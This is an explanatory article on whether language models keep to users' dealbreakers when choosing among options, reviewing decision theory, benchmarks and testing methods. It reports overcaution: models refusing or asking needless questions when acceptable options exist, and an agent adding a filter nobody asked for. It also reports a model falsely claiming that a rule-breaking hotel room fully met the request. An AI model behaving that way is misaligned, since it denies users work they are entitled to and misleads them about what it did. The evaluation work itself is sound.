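# Whether language models keep to stated dealbreakers when choosing among options, and what in-context reasoning examples change

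## What a dealbreaker asks of a choice

A user looking for a flat might give a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, a list of flats and ask it to pick one that allows a dog and, ideally, has good light, a short commute and a decent kitchen. The dog rule is a dealbreaker, or hard constraint, which is a condition an option must meet however good it is otherwise. Light, commute and kitchen are soft preferences, which the user may trade off against other things. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *U-Define* for people who plan with language models. In one of their cases, cooking for someone with a gluten sensitivity, the gluten rule is fixed but the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is open.

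Whether a condition is a dealbreaker depends on the user, not on what the condition is about. A short commute is a soft preference for most people but a dealbreaker for someone who has to reach a dialysis clinic three times a week.

A model can make two errors when given a dealbreaker. A violation is choosing or accepting an option that breaks a stated dealbreaker. A false rejection is turning down an acceptable option, usually because the model has treated a soft preference as a dealbreaker. A test has to measure both errors, because a model that turned down every option would never commit a violation.

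### Weighing and screening

Weighing, which decision researchers call compensatory choice, means adding up an option's merits and faults, so that a merit can make up for a fault. The chooser usually scores each option on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight for the attribute's importance, and takes the option with the highest total. Screening, or non-compensatory choice, means removing every option that fails a dealbreaker before comparing the rest.

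Suppose there are three flats. The dog rule has a weight of 0.4 and each soft preference has a weight of 0.2.

| Flat | Allows a dog (0.4) | Light (0.2) | Commute (0.2) | Kitchen (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Flat A is lovely, but its landlord refuses dogs. It scores 0 for the dog rule and 0.2 for each of the other three criteria, for a total of 0.60. Flat B scores 0.4 for the dog rule and 0.16 for everything else, for a total of 0.56. A chooser who weighs the criteria picks A, where the user cannot live. A chooser who screens removes A, compares B and C on the soft preferences, and picks B because it scores 0.16 to C's 0.12.

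The weigher gave the dog rule twice the weight of anything else on the list, and A won anyway. So a model could mention the rule, call it the user's top priority, and still recommend A.

### When a big enough weight does the job

One might try to repair weighing by giving the dog rule more weight. This works, but only above a certain point.

Assume that each dealbreaker is pass-or-fail (a score of 1 or 0) and that soft scores lie between 0 and 1. Let $D$ be the total weight of all the dealbreakers, $d$ the weight of one of them, and $S$ the total weight of the soft preferences. The worst acceptable option passes every dealbreaker and scores 0 on everything soft, for a total of $D$. The most tempting unacceptable option fails that one dealbreaker and is perfect otherwise, for a total of $D - d + S$. The acceptable option is sure to win only if

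$$D > D - d + S, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d > S.$$

Each dealbreaker's weight must exceed the total weight of the soft preferences. If it does, and at least one option passes, weighing and screening give the same result, because no failing option can score highest and the passing options all have the same $D$, so only their soft scores separate them.

In the flat example, $S$ is 0.6 and the dog rule has a weight of 0.4, so the weights don't guarantee that the rule is kept. A leads B by 0.44 on the soft preferences, so a weight just above 0.44 would have been enough on this list. But that weight would fail on another list, where the only flat that takes dogs is darker and further out than B. A right answer on one list is therefore weak evidence that a chooser's weights are safe.

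The condition gets harder to meet as requests get longer. If all the weights must sum to 1, a single dealbreaker needs more than half of the total. With three dealbreakers, each must outweigh all the soft preferences together, so the soft preferences must share less than a quarter of the total. Adding a fourth soft preference with a weight of 0.2 would raise the weight the dog rule must exceed from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the user feels no differently about the dog. This may be part of why numeric weights work badly in practice. Some earlier planning systems let users set a number for how strict each condition was. Lee and colleagues report that users found these controls hard to interpret, since users may not know which number to pick or what it does.

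The pass-or-fail assumption is also necessary. If the rent limit is $1,500 and the chooser gives partial credit for near misses, a flat at $1,515 might score 0.99 on rent. It then loses only a hundredth of the rent weight, which a slightly better kitchen can make up for. No fixed weight can prevent this for every near miss. To reject every flat over the limit, the chooser has to turn the rent into a yes or a no before weighting it, and doing that is already a form of screening.

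No weight can make a chooser who takes the highest total reject every option, because a non-empty list always has a highest total. If A is the only flat on offer, this chooser takes it, whether the dog rule weighs 0.4 or 40. To be able to answer "none of these", the chooser has to add a minimum score, which is reliable only if the condition on weights holds. With a dog weight of 0.7, a minimum of 0.7 separates the flats correctly, because every flat that takes dogs reaches it and a flat that refuses them can get 0.6 at most. With the original weight of 0.4, no minimum works, because any cut-off high enough to exclude A (0.60) also excludes B and C. Screening doesn't need a minimum score, because if every flat fails, none is left on the list.

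### How people choose

Psychologists studied this distinction for decades before anyone gave such requests to a language model. They described several non-compensatory rules, which do not all treat a dealbreaker the same way.

The conjunctive rule, under which an option must reach a cut-off on every attribute, is the closest to a plain list of dealbreakers. Einhorn compared this rule and the disjunctive rule, under which an option needs to excel on only one attribute, with the usual weighted sum, and found that the two rules fitted certain decision data better. According to Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, Einhorn also showed that the conjunctive rule suits decisions in which wrongly accepting an option has serious consequences. Signing a lease on a flat that bars the dog is that kind of mistake. But if the chooser applies the rule to every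 attribute, it can reject suitable options. A cut-off of 0.5 for light rules out both B and C, and the user is told that nothing is suitable when two flats were.

Under the lexicographic rule, the chooser takes the option that is best on the most important attribute and moves to the next attribute only to break a tie. If the dog rule comes first, A is eliminated and B and C tie. If commute comes second, C wins by 0.3 to 0.2. The rule enforces the dealbreaker but handles the soft preferences crudely, because it ignores B's better light and kitchen once commute has broken the tie.

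A looser version ignores small differences on the leading attribute. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that this can produce circular preferences. For example, an employer hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their scores are within a few points of each other, in which case experience decides. Suppose that each of three applicants scores slightly higher than the one before but has less experience, and that the first and third scores are far enough apart for intelligence to decide. The employer then prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Tversky tested for this pattern using gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He selected eight students because a preliminary session suggested they might behave this way. Six of them showed circular preferences, choosing by payoff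 when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. A dealbreaker with a fixed cut-off cannot cause this, because whether a flat passes does not depend on which flat it is compared with.

The best-known rule of the family is elimination by aspects, which Tversky (1972) proposed as a theory of choice in *Elimination by aspects*. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as allowing dogs or costing less than some amount. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe the procedure in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. The chooser considers the aspects that some but not all remaining options have, draws one at random with probability proportional to its weight, and removes every option without it. The chooser repeats these steps until one option is left.

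The procedure can violate the dealbreaker in the flat request, even though its name suggests exactly what the request calls for. If a soft preference counts as present when its score is at least 0.5, flat A has light, commute and kitchen, while flat B meets only the dog rule. The chooser has a 40% chance of drawing the dog rule first. In the other 60% of cases, it draws something only A has and eliminates B, so the user gets the flat that bars the dog. The procedure also never ends in "none of these". If no flat takes dogs, the dog rule doesn't separate any of them, so it never enters the draw.

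It works to apply the dealbreakers first and then weigh the options that remain. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, describe a home-hunter who sets a limit on commuting time, then on rent, then on bedrooms, then requires that the home permit dogs, and who may stop eliminating and weigh up the finalists. For the flat request, the chooser would apply only the dealbreakers as limits and weigh everything else. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, notes that pure elimination need not produce a ranking, so a chooser whose pick turns out to be unavailable may have to start again. A chooser who screened and then weighed has a runner-up, and can go straight from B to C.

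Whether people screen options or weigh them depends heavily on how many options they have. In the experiments that Payne reviews, people tended to weigh two options but switched to elimination or to the conjunctive rule when they faced many. In one experiment 17 of 18 subjects switched, and in another 14 of 25 did. Adding more attributes per option did not have the same effect on the choice of rule. Layout also mattered, since people in an experiment by Bettman and Kakkar took in information option by option or attribute by attribute depending on how the display arranged it.

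The leading explanation is that people trade accuracy against effort. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, tested this first by simulation. They programmed ten choice rules, ran each on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, and measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. When attribute weights were very unequal, the lexicographic rule reached about 90% of the accuracy of full weighing with about 40% of the effort. A combined rule, which eliminated options until three or fewer remained and then weighed those, did well in every condition without time pressure. When the researchers severely capped the number of steps, the accuracy of full weighing fell as low as 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Elimination by aspects then became the most accurate rule in three of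 four settings.

They then watched 16 students make 40 choices each between gambles, on a screen that hid every number until the student moved the cursor over it. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, the students shifted clearly towards comparing all the gambles on one attribute at a time, as elimination and lexicographic choice do. On a scale from −1 (entirely by attribute) to +1 (entirely by option), the average moved from −0.12 to −0.37. A 15-second limit moved it only from −0.22 to −0.28, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The time-pressure result is weak on its own, but Pachur (2022), summarizing later work, also reports that people rely more on non-compensatory rules under time pressure, or when they have to do a second task at the same time. *When time is money* found that people can fail to adapt well when different features of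 the choice call for opposite adjustments.

I would be a mistake to carry the word "accuracy" over from this research to dealbreakers.

 

Payne and colleagues scored each choice by how far its weighted total exceeded the average for a random pick, as a share of the largest possible gain. On the three flats, a random pick averages 0.56, so choosing A scores 1 and choosing B scores 0, the same as picking at random. This measure makes sense for gambles, where a bigger prize can make up for a smaller chance of winning. With a dealbreaker, it can give the top score to an option the user cannot accept. People in these experiments screened options to save effort, but a dealbreaker calls for screening even when there are only two flats and plenty of time to compare them, which is when people are most inclined to weigh strengths against weaknesses.

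### Solved examples and written reasoning

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. A solved case in the prompt, called an in-context example, can therefore change the answer to the next case. If the prompt contains two hotel requests, each followed by a correct pick, the model becomes more likely to pick in the same way after a third request. It can imitate the examples without any training, so its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. OpenAI made the technique widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, which could take on many new tasks when given a handful of examples. In 2022, researchers at Google added written working to the examples, and large models that imitated the working solved many more arithmetic word problems. Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer is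 called a chain of thought. Other researchers found that year that simply telling a model to think step by step could also produce one. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which routinely write a long chain of thought before answering.

A model's written reasoning matters because its answer depends on that text. Once the model has written that flat A refuses dogs and is out, it is less likely to recommend A. If it starts with A's light and kitchen, it has already written a case for A before it reaches the dog. A dealbreaker-first example is an in-context example whose written reasoning checks every dealbreaker before any soft preference. For a hotel request that requires step-free access, the reasoning would check each hotel, rule out those with steps, and only then compare pools and breakfasts. The model may still not follow this pattern. Lee and colleagues compare prompts and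 examples to soft constraints for this reason, since they influence what a model does without guaranteeing that it complies. The same is true of a dealbreaker stated in a prompt, even though the user means it as a hard rule.

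## How to test for violations, and what tests have found

A tester can learn very little from a single right answer about how a model chose. A model that picks flat B may have screened out A, weighed all the features and happened to get this list right, or simply picked the second option. To tell these methods apart, the tester needs many lists, built so that the wrong methods give wrong answers.

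### Building the lists

A good test mixes lists where one option passes every dealbreaker, lists where several pass, and lists where none does. They allow different mistakes.

| Options that pass | Model picks a forbidden option | Model picks nothing | Model picks a worse acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Violation | False rejection | Cannot happen |
| Several | Violation | False rejection | Preference error |
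| None | Violation | Correct | Cannot happen |

Picking C over B is a mistake, but the user can still live in C with the dog, so the tester should not count it as a violation. Lists with no passing option measure violations most cleanly, because any pick is a violation. The test also needs lists with a passing option, to check whether the model wrongly rejects options that pass.

The forbidden option should also be the most attractive on the list. If the flats that refuse dogs are also dark and far from work, a model that ignores the dog rule will still choose correctly. It also helps to vary how much better the forbidden option is otherwise, because a model that weighs the rule against other features may break it only when the advantage is large.

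In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built product catalogues along these lines to test AI agents (models that act through software, here by shopping on simulated websites). In each catalogue, exactly one product meets every hard requirement, and it is also the best of the qualifying products on every stated preference, so the right choice doesn't depend on how the user would trade one preference against another. The catalogue also includes near misses, some of which beat the right product on a preference but break a hard requirement, while others meet every requirement but do worse on a preference. An agent that sorts by price and takes the top result therefore buys the wrong product. The researchers invented all the product names so that a model could not rely on what it remembered about real products.

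Controls show whether the dealbreaker affected the model's choice. In one control, the tester presents the same list without the dog rule, which makes A the best choice. A model that picks B both times was not responding to the rule. Another control rewords the rule as a preference, such as "a place that takes dogs would be a bonus". If no flat on the list takes dogs, "none of these" is the right answer to the original request but a false rejection to the reworded one.

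Such pairs are worth scoring together, as Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* for apartment choice, meeting scheduling and two kinds of allocation problem. In one half of each pair the model could act, and in the other it had to ask a question or propose loosening a constraint. A model that always asked or always proposed a change could do well on one half but would get no pair right. In their October 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 92.57% of individual decisions right and 85.56% of pairs.

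The tester also has to shuffle the options. On 20 of the CAVEAT shopping tasks, run three times each, GPT-5.6 Sol (an OpenAI model from July 2026, set to low reasoning effort) bought the right product 60 times out of 60 from a neutral listing. When the site placed the products it favoured first, the model bought the right one 45 times out of 60. The tester has to vary the order of the user's requirements too. In a separate experiment, Li, Epperson and colleagues gave the same model, at high reasoning effort, two preferences without saying which mattered more. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought the product that was best on the first preference among those it had looked at. When the researchers swapped the order, it bought the best one on the other preference, now named first, in 41 of 50. A test that always puts the dealbreaker first may therefore overstate how well the model keeps to it when a user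 mentions it last.

### Counting the errors

Overall accuracy does not distinguish violations from false rejections. Suppose two models each answer 270 of 300 lists correctly, for 90% accuracy, but one makes 30 violations and the other makes 30 false rejections. Users of the first model may sign leases on flats that bar their dogs, while users of the second have to search again. The tester should report the two rates separately, with violations as a share of the lists that contain a forbidden option and false rejections as a share of the lists that contain an acceptable one.

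Software can do this scoring if each option has a label and the facts about it are stored as data. Free-text answers often need a second model as a judge, and a person then has to check its judgments. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a benchmark of whether models keep to constraints during long brainstorming conversations, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges and had four people label validation sets by hand.

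Scoring programs can reject answers for their format alone. In the main run of *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 requests that no option could satisfy, but every answer failed the full check because it left empty a field that the program required and the instructions had not clearly specified. In a follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrapped 501 of 540 first replies in formatting marks that the program rejected. These errors are not failures of judgement, so they need a separate count.

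Then there is chance. A model that commits 18 violations in 200 trials has an observed rate of 9%, but its true rate could easily be 7% or 12%. Wilson's formula gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With observed rate $\hat p$, number of trials $n$, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

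If a model violates a dealbreaker in 18 of 200 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true violation rate is about 5.8% to 13.8%. If it commits no violations in 60 trials, the interval still extends up to about 6%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and repeats of the same request usually aren't. If a tester runs 20 requests ten times each, a request that leads to a violation once will probably do so again. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 200 trials carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 3% to 23%. To account for this, Li, Epperson and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all its repeats. For a fixed number of trials, writing more requests is generally better than repeating the same ones.

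When comparing two prompts, a tester needs more than 600 independent trials with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 9% to 5%. Running both prompts on the same lists usually reduces that number, because the difficulty of the lists then affects both equally.

### FTF-Bench

In *First Things First* (September 2026), Ju, Xu and colleagues introduced FTF-Bench, a benchmark for almost exactly the problem in the flat request. It contains more than 3,500 pairs, each made up of a screenshot and a request. The screenshots come from shopping, booking, and map or ride-hailing apps, so a model has to read the options off an image before choosing among them. The models they tested are all from 2025 or earlier.

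They call dealbreakers must-haves and soft preferences nice-to-haves. Each case consists of an image $I$, the options $O$ in that image, the must-haves $R^+$ and the nice-to-haves $R^-$. For an option $o$ and a requirement $r$, $\text{sat}(o, r)$ is 1 if the option meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The valid options are

$$S^+ = \Big\{\, o \in O : \prod_{r \in R^+} \text{sat}(o, r) = 1 \,\Big\}.$$

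This formula expresses screening, since a single zero makes the product zero. A case is "single-answer" if $S^+$ contains one option, "multiple-answer" if it contains two or more, and "unanswerable" if it is empty.

For multiple-answer cases, the definition filters the valid options on each nice-to-have in order of priority. Read literally, this turns a preference into a dealbreaker: if none of the remaining options has a sea view, filtering on it removes them all. The instructions to the models avoid this by comparing options, so that one meeting priorities 1, 2 and 3 beats one meeting 1, 2, 4 and 5. Under this lexicographic rule, a model that reasonably preferred the second option would get the case wrong without breaking any must-have.

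Doubao 1.6, a model from ByteDance, drafted the cases. For single-answer cases, it was told to choose the correct option first, then write the smallest set of must-haves that singled it out, and then arrange the nice-to-haves so that a wrong option met more of the important ones. For unanswerable cases, every option had to fail one or two must-haves, but at least one option had to meet each must-have. It was also told to include some nice-to-haves that most options met, to suggest that a perfect choice existed. A model then rewrote the requirements as a conversational request, and human annotators checked the result.

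Ju and colleagues gave each model the conversational request in a plain setting, and the same requirements already sorted into must-haves and nice-to-haves in a labelled setting. The table gives accuracy in percent for the plain setting, then the labelled one.

| Model | Single-answer | Multiple-answer | Unanswerable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.91 → 88.89 | 82.26 → 84.20 | 78.55 → 81.72 | 81.75 → 84.26 |
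| GPT-5 | 85.21 → 83.57 | 78.10 → 80.73 | 80.24 → 82.95 | 80.86 → 82.49 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 78.66 → 80.09 | 76.99 → 81.70 | 84.05 → 83.80 | 80.59 → 82.24 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.78 → 82.67 | 80.03 → 80.41 | 83.09 → 83.31 | 79.68 → 82.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.25 → 70.66 | 70.17 → 70.55 | 50.58 → 53.08 | 66.57 → 67.72 |
| Llama 4 | 55.48 → 58.36 | 54.45 → 55.93 | 36.94 → 44.43 | 51.99 → 55.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.76 → 71.26 | 35.12 → 74.75 | 29.62 → 83.09 | 34.48 → 77.60 |
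| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.99 → 61.16 | 20.10 → 58.25 | 18.64 → 47.59 | 21.05 → 57.69 |

The unanswerable column gives the closest estimate of a violation rate, because the only correct output there is a refusal. GPT-5 gave something else about 20% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21%. Those outputs are violations, except for any that were unreadable. Errors in the other two columns include both violations and false rejections, and those in the multiple-answer column also include preference errors.

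Ju and colleagues conclude from the labelled scores that models fail mainly because they misread which requirements are mandatory. This fits two of the Qwen models, whose averages rose by 37 and 43 points, and four versions of LLaVA, an older open model, which also gained a lot. But it doesn't fit the strongest models, because labels raised GPT-5's average by less than two points and Gemini's by two and a half, leaving most of their errors in place. GPT-5 did slightly worse with labels on single-answer cases. Some of the remaining errors may come from misreading the screenshot, which labels wouldn't fix.

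Two worked examples show the two main errors. In one, the user must have a king bed and room for four guests, and would like a balcony and a partial ocean view. No room has both must-haves. The model recommended a room for four with two double beds, a balcony and the view, and claimed that it fully met the request. This is a violation, because the model put the optional features ahead of the required king bed. In the other example, the user needs a room for two at no more than $300 a night and would prefer a rating of at least 8.5. The model replied that no room met the requirements, although three rooms met both must-haves. This is a false rejection, because the model treated the preferred rating as a must-have.

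During checking, the annotators often saw models break must-haves, and only sometimes saw them treat a nice-to-have as mandatory. The accuracy scores don't separate these two errors, so it is hard to assess what Ju and colleagues say about model size. They suggest that the 7B Qwen model (7 billion parameters) couldn't tell must-haves from nice-to-haves, and that the 72B model failed because it treated every stated condition as mandatory. A model that did so should refuse too often and therefore do well on unanswerable cases, but the 72B model got only 29.62% of those right with the plain request, its worst result of the three.

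Results on a subset of the benchmark give another reason to be wary of the low Qwen scores. Ju and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the benchmark for training experiments. With the plain request, the 7B model averaged 39.78% on that subset, compared with 21.05% on the whole benchmark. A score on a random sample of about 350 cases should rarely differ from the full score by more than four or five points, and for Gemini, o3 and the 32B model the difference was between one and three. Something other than the choice of cases probably changed between the two runs, and if so, the 72B model's 34.48% may also be unreliable.

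The cases also needed a lot of repair. Human checks found errors in 28.62% of Doubao's draft answers, and annotators called 20.13% of the questions unreasonable. Only about 70% of drafts had both a reasonable question and a correct answer. At least two annotators reviewed each case, which should have caught most of these problems, but some mistakes presumably survived. Even a few percent would matter when the best models score near 80%. Doubao also judged the answers and was one of the models tested. Its average shows no sign of favouritism, since it was about level with GPT-5's, although Doubao did get the highest plain score on unanswerable cases.

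Those unanswerable scores depended heavily on temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each next token. Ju and colleagues found this by rerunning Doubao at six temperatures.

| Temperature | Unanswerable (%) | Single-answer (%) | Multiple-answer (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 84.1 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 80.6 |
| 0.2 | 73.6 | 88.2 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| 0.4 | 62.3 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
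| 0.6 | 61.4 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| 0.8 | 77.6 | 90.2 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| 1.0 | 77.8 | 89.5 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

Ju and colleagues describe the refusal behaviour as stable, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in accuracy from 84% to 61% on the cases that call for refusal. That fall is several times larger than the gaps between the four leading models in the main results, so their order on these cases means little. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.2, the average rose by only one point, which hid a rise of nearly ten points in single-answer accuracy and a fall of just over ten in unanswerable accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the model became more likely to name an option, which would help when a valid one exists and cause a violation when none does.

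FTF-Bench probably makes models look better than they would in ordinary use, because its evaluation prompt explains how to screen options. The prompt includes the rules that missing any must-have disqualifies a product and that nice-to-haves matter only if several products remain, along with the sentence to output if nothing qualifies. Someone looking for a flat rarely includes such instructions. A model that picks a forbidden option one time in five even with these instructions might well do worse without them, but FTF-Bench can't confirm this because it has no version that leaves them out.

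### Meeting the limits but missing the preferences

Some tests appear to show the reverse problem, in which agents respect the hard constraints but choose badly among the options that pass. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, October 2025) reported this for travel planning. The agents talked with a simulated user, searched a database of hotels, flights and park permits, and recommended a trip. Each request combined hard constraints, such as a budget or a group size, with one goal, such as the lowest price or the most items from a wish list.

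A recommendation was acceptable if it met all the hard constraints. The researchers found every acceptable trip by exhaustive search, so they could check whether the agent's choice was among the best 10% of those trips. The table shows, in percent, how often the agent's choice was acceptable and how often it was in the best 10%.

| Model | Acceptable: hotel only | Acceptable: hotel and flight | Acceptable: hotel, flight and permit | Acceptable: average | In best 10%: average |
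|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5 | 89.9 | 74.3 | 86.9 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.4 | 68.1 | 54.3 | 70.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 47.8 | 28.6 | 51.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.0 | 17.4 | 2.9 | 32.8 | 18.0 |

According to the paper's summary, agents "reliably meet constraints but fail to optimize preferences". That is a fair description of GPT-5 on hotels, but a poor one of Claude Opus 4, which failed to produce an acceptable trip almost 30% of the time, or of GPT-4o, which failed about half the time. The measure was also lenient, because a reply with several recommendations counted as acceptable if at least one passed.

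Dividing the last column by the one before it roughly measures how well a model chose once it had met the constraints. About 67% of GPT-5's acceptable trips were in the best 10%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 55% for Qwen3-32B. Across all ten models, this share ranged from 45% to 67%, while the acceptable rate ranged from 24% to 87%. So the models differed more in whether they met the constraints than in how well they chose among acceptable trips. Models had trouble with both in 2025, and COMPASS doesn't show that poor choices among acceptable trips had replaced broken constraints as the problem.

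Constraint failures in COMPASS often had little to do with tempting options, though. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 made a coordination error by booking a hotel and a flight whose dates didn't match. GPT-5 and the Claude models kept a high rate of acceptable trips with eight or more constraints, but most other models dropped sharply beyond seven. Choosing well among acceptable trips depended largely on searching enough. GPT-5's choice was in the best 5% of acceptable trips more than 80% of the time when a request needed only one search, but around 60% of the time when it needed more than five.

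The search tools probably also made screening easier than it is in FTF-Bench. An agent could filter for hotels that accept pets and are under a certain price, so it never saw the others and couldn't choose one for an attractive feature such as a pool. But filters also make it easy to add a condition the user never set. While looking for the cheapest trip to Yellowstone, GPT-5 restricted its search to bookings with free cancellation, which may have removed cheaper trips that met every stated requirement.

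In a case from August 2026, a model met every constraint but still showed the preference problem. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Commerce World*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to buy a product that cost no more than $140 and had a warranty of at least 12 months, and to put quality first among the products that qualified. The model narrowed its search to two candidates, both with 24-month warranties.

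| Item | Price | Quality score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $91 | 82 | Chosen |
| B | $108 | 96 | The right choice |

Claude bought A. It kept to both dealbreakers but then seems to have treated a lower price as better, although the user cared about price only as a limit. It scored 0.714 out of 1, with credit for respecting the limits, relaxing some optional filters in the right order and recording both candidates. A test that checked only whether the purchase went through would have counted it as a success.

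In another run, though, a buyer agent chose a cheaper item with supporting reviews over the one that met a safety check the user had required, and got no credit. That requirement made the choice a violation, whereas choosing the cheaper item in Claude's case was a preference error. A tester who sees agents drift towards low prices should therefore expect both kinds of error.

On the 20 tasks about preferences, scores for ten models from 2026 ranged from 61.7% for Mistral Medium 3.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 89.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.7%. With only 20 tasks, small differences aren't meaningful. The scores also include partial credit, so they can't be converted into violation rates. Fan and colleagues sorted each failed run by its main cause, but their "choice" category combines violated constraints with inferior selections.

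In the larger CAVEAT tasks, from September 2026, each catalogue held 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. With a neutral listing, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product 90% of the time. When the site promoted other products, the model never bought the best one in 50 runs. All 50 purchases still met the hard requirements, but the model stopped on the first page and bought a worse product.

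### Results from late 2026

Newer models seem to make fewer violations when the task is clear and the facts are in the text. GPT-5.6 Sol made the correct purchase in 60 of 60 runs, choosing from catalogues full of near misses, some of which were better on a preference but broke a hard requirement. The runs covered only 20 tasks, so they can't rule out a violation rate of several percent. The same model at the same reasoning effort was right in 91.0% of runs across all nine simulated marketplaces, so the perfect result doesn't extend to every setting.

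The October 2026 results from Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that errors have moved towards excessive caution. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 requests that no option could satisfy, whereas the best models on FTF-Bench had missed between 16% and 22% with the plain request. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. Not all of these are strictly false rejections, because a model could also ask a needless question about preferences. The effect on the user is similar, since the model didn't choose an acceptable flat that was available.

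The comparison with FTF-Bench is loose because *Ask, Relax, or Act?* used no screenshots and included a proposal to change the constraints among its four possible answers, so the model could infer that some requests might be impossible. The caution also depended partly on the instructions. On a separate set of pairs, GPT-6 Astra got 76.67% right, and 98.33% when the instructions for the same problems spelled out what each type of answer had to contain.

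Results from office work are less encouraging. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports October results in which 918 of 2,304 answered runs (40%) contained a violation. The four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed violations in 22% to 24% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in more than half, and ranked below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. These agents were carrying out work tasks instead of choosing from a list, so the figures provide little evidence of how often a current model would choose an option that violates a stated dealbreaker. But a newer model may not keep to rules better than an older one, so testers should rerun the same lists whenever the model changes.

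## Finding out why a violation happened

A tester can measure how often a model picks a flat that bars the user's dog without learning why, and the fix depends on the reason. Marking the need for a dog-friendly flat as essential will help a model that mistook it for a preference, but it probably won't help one that loses track of the options in a list of 200.

The tester should first ask the model, in a fresh conversation, whether flat A takes dogs. If the model answers yes, it has misread the listing, and there may be nothing wrong with how it chose. If it answers no, five causes remain.

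| Possible cause | Probe | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model took the dealbreaker for a preference | Label each condition as required or optional | Violations mostly disappear |
| The model forgot the condition | Ask it to restate the conditions just before it chooses | It leaves out the condition or changes it |
| The model can state the condition but doesn't use it | Delete the condition and rerun the same list | It picks the forbidden option just as often |
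| A striking attribute outweighed the condition | Make that attribute stronger or weaker in steps | Violations rise and fall with it |
| There were too many options | Rerun with only the forbidden option and an acceptable one | It picks the acceptable one |

The order of the probes matters because earlier causes can distort the results of later probes. If a model misreads the dog rule as a preference, it is right to weigh the rule against the light, so a test for weighing would wrongly count the misreading as a weighing error.

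### A dealbreaker read as a preference

A model may violate a dealbreaker because the user didn't mark it as one. For example, a renter might write "I have a dog, and I'd love somewhere bright and close to work" without saying that the flat must allow dogs. To check whether this caused the violation, the tester can list the same conditions under the headings "required" and "optional" and keep the flats the same. In FTF-Bench, such labels hardly helped the strongest models, so mistaking dealbreakers for preferences probably explains few of their errors.

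Adding words to a prompt can change a choice regardless of what the words mean, so this probe needs a control. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included one in *The Model Says Walk*, their study of conditions that users leave unstated. In their question about moving a couch, the unstated condition is that nobody can carry a couch alone. They added a clause stating this to one version of the prompt and a clause of similar length about the couch's grey cover to another. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the gains from the first clause came from its content.

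A label might also work by making the model give the dog rule more weight, without correcting any misreading. The tester can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to sort the original unlabelled conditions. If it sorts them correctly and labels still reduce violations, misreading is probably not the main cause.

### A forgotten condition

A language model rereads the whole conversation each time it answers, unless the surrounding software has cut or summarised earlier turns. The tester should therefore first check that the dog rule is still in the text the model receives. If it is, the tester can copy the conversation up to the point just before the model chooses, and ask it there to restate the user's conditions. Asking in the original conversation would remind the model of those conditions.

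Kruthof (2026) used this method on seven models in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, the revised version of *Models Recall What They Violate*. Each model wrote a research proposal from one of 38 briefs, which contained five to eight hard constraints such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size. In the main condition, a scripted user then pressed for changes over six turns, for example by asking for more novelty or another component. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the brief in a separate call, and its answer never entered the main conversation.

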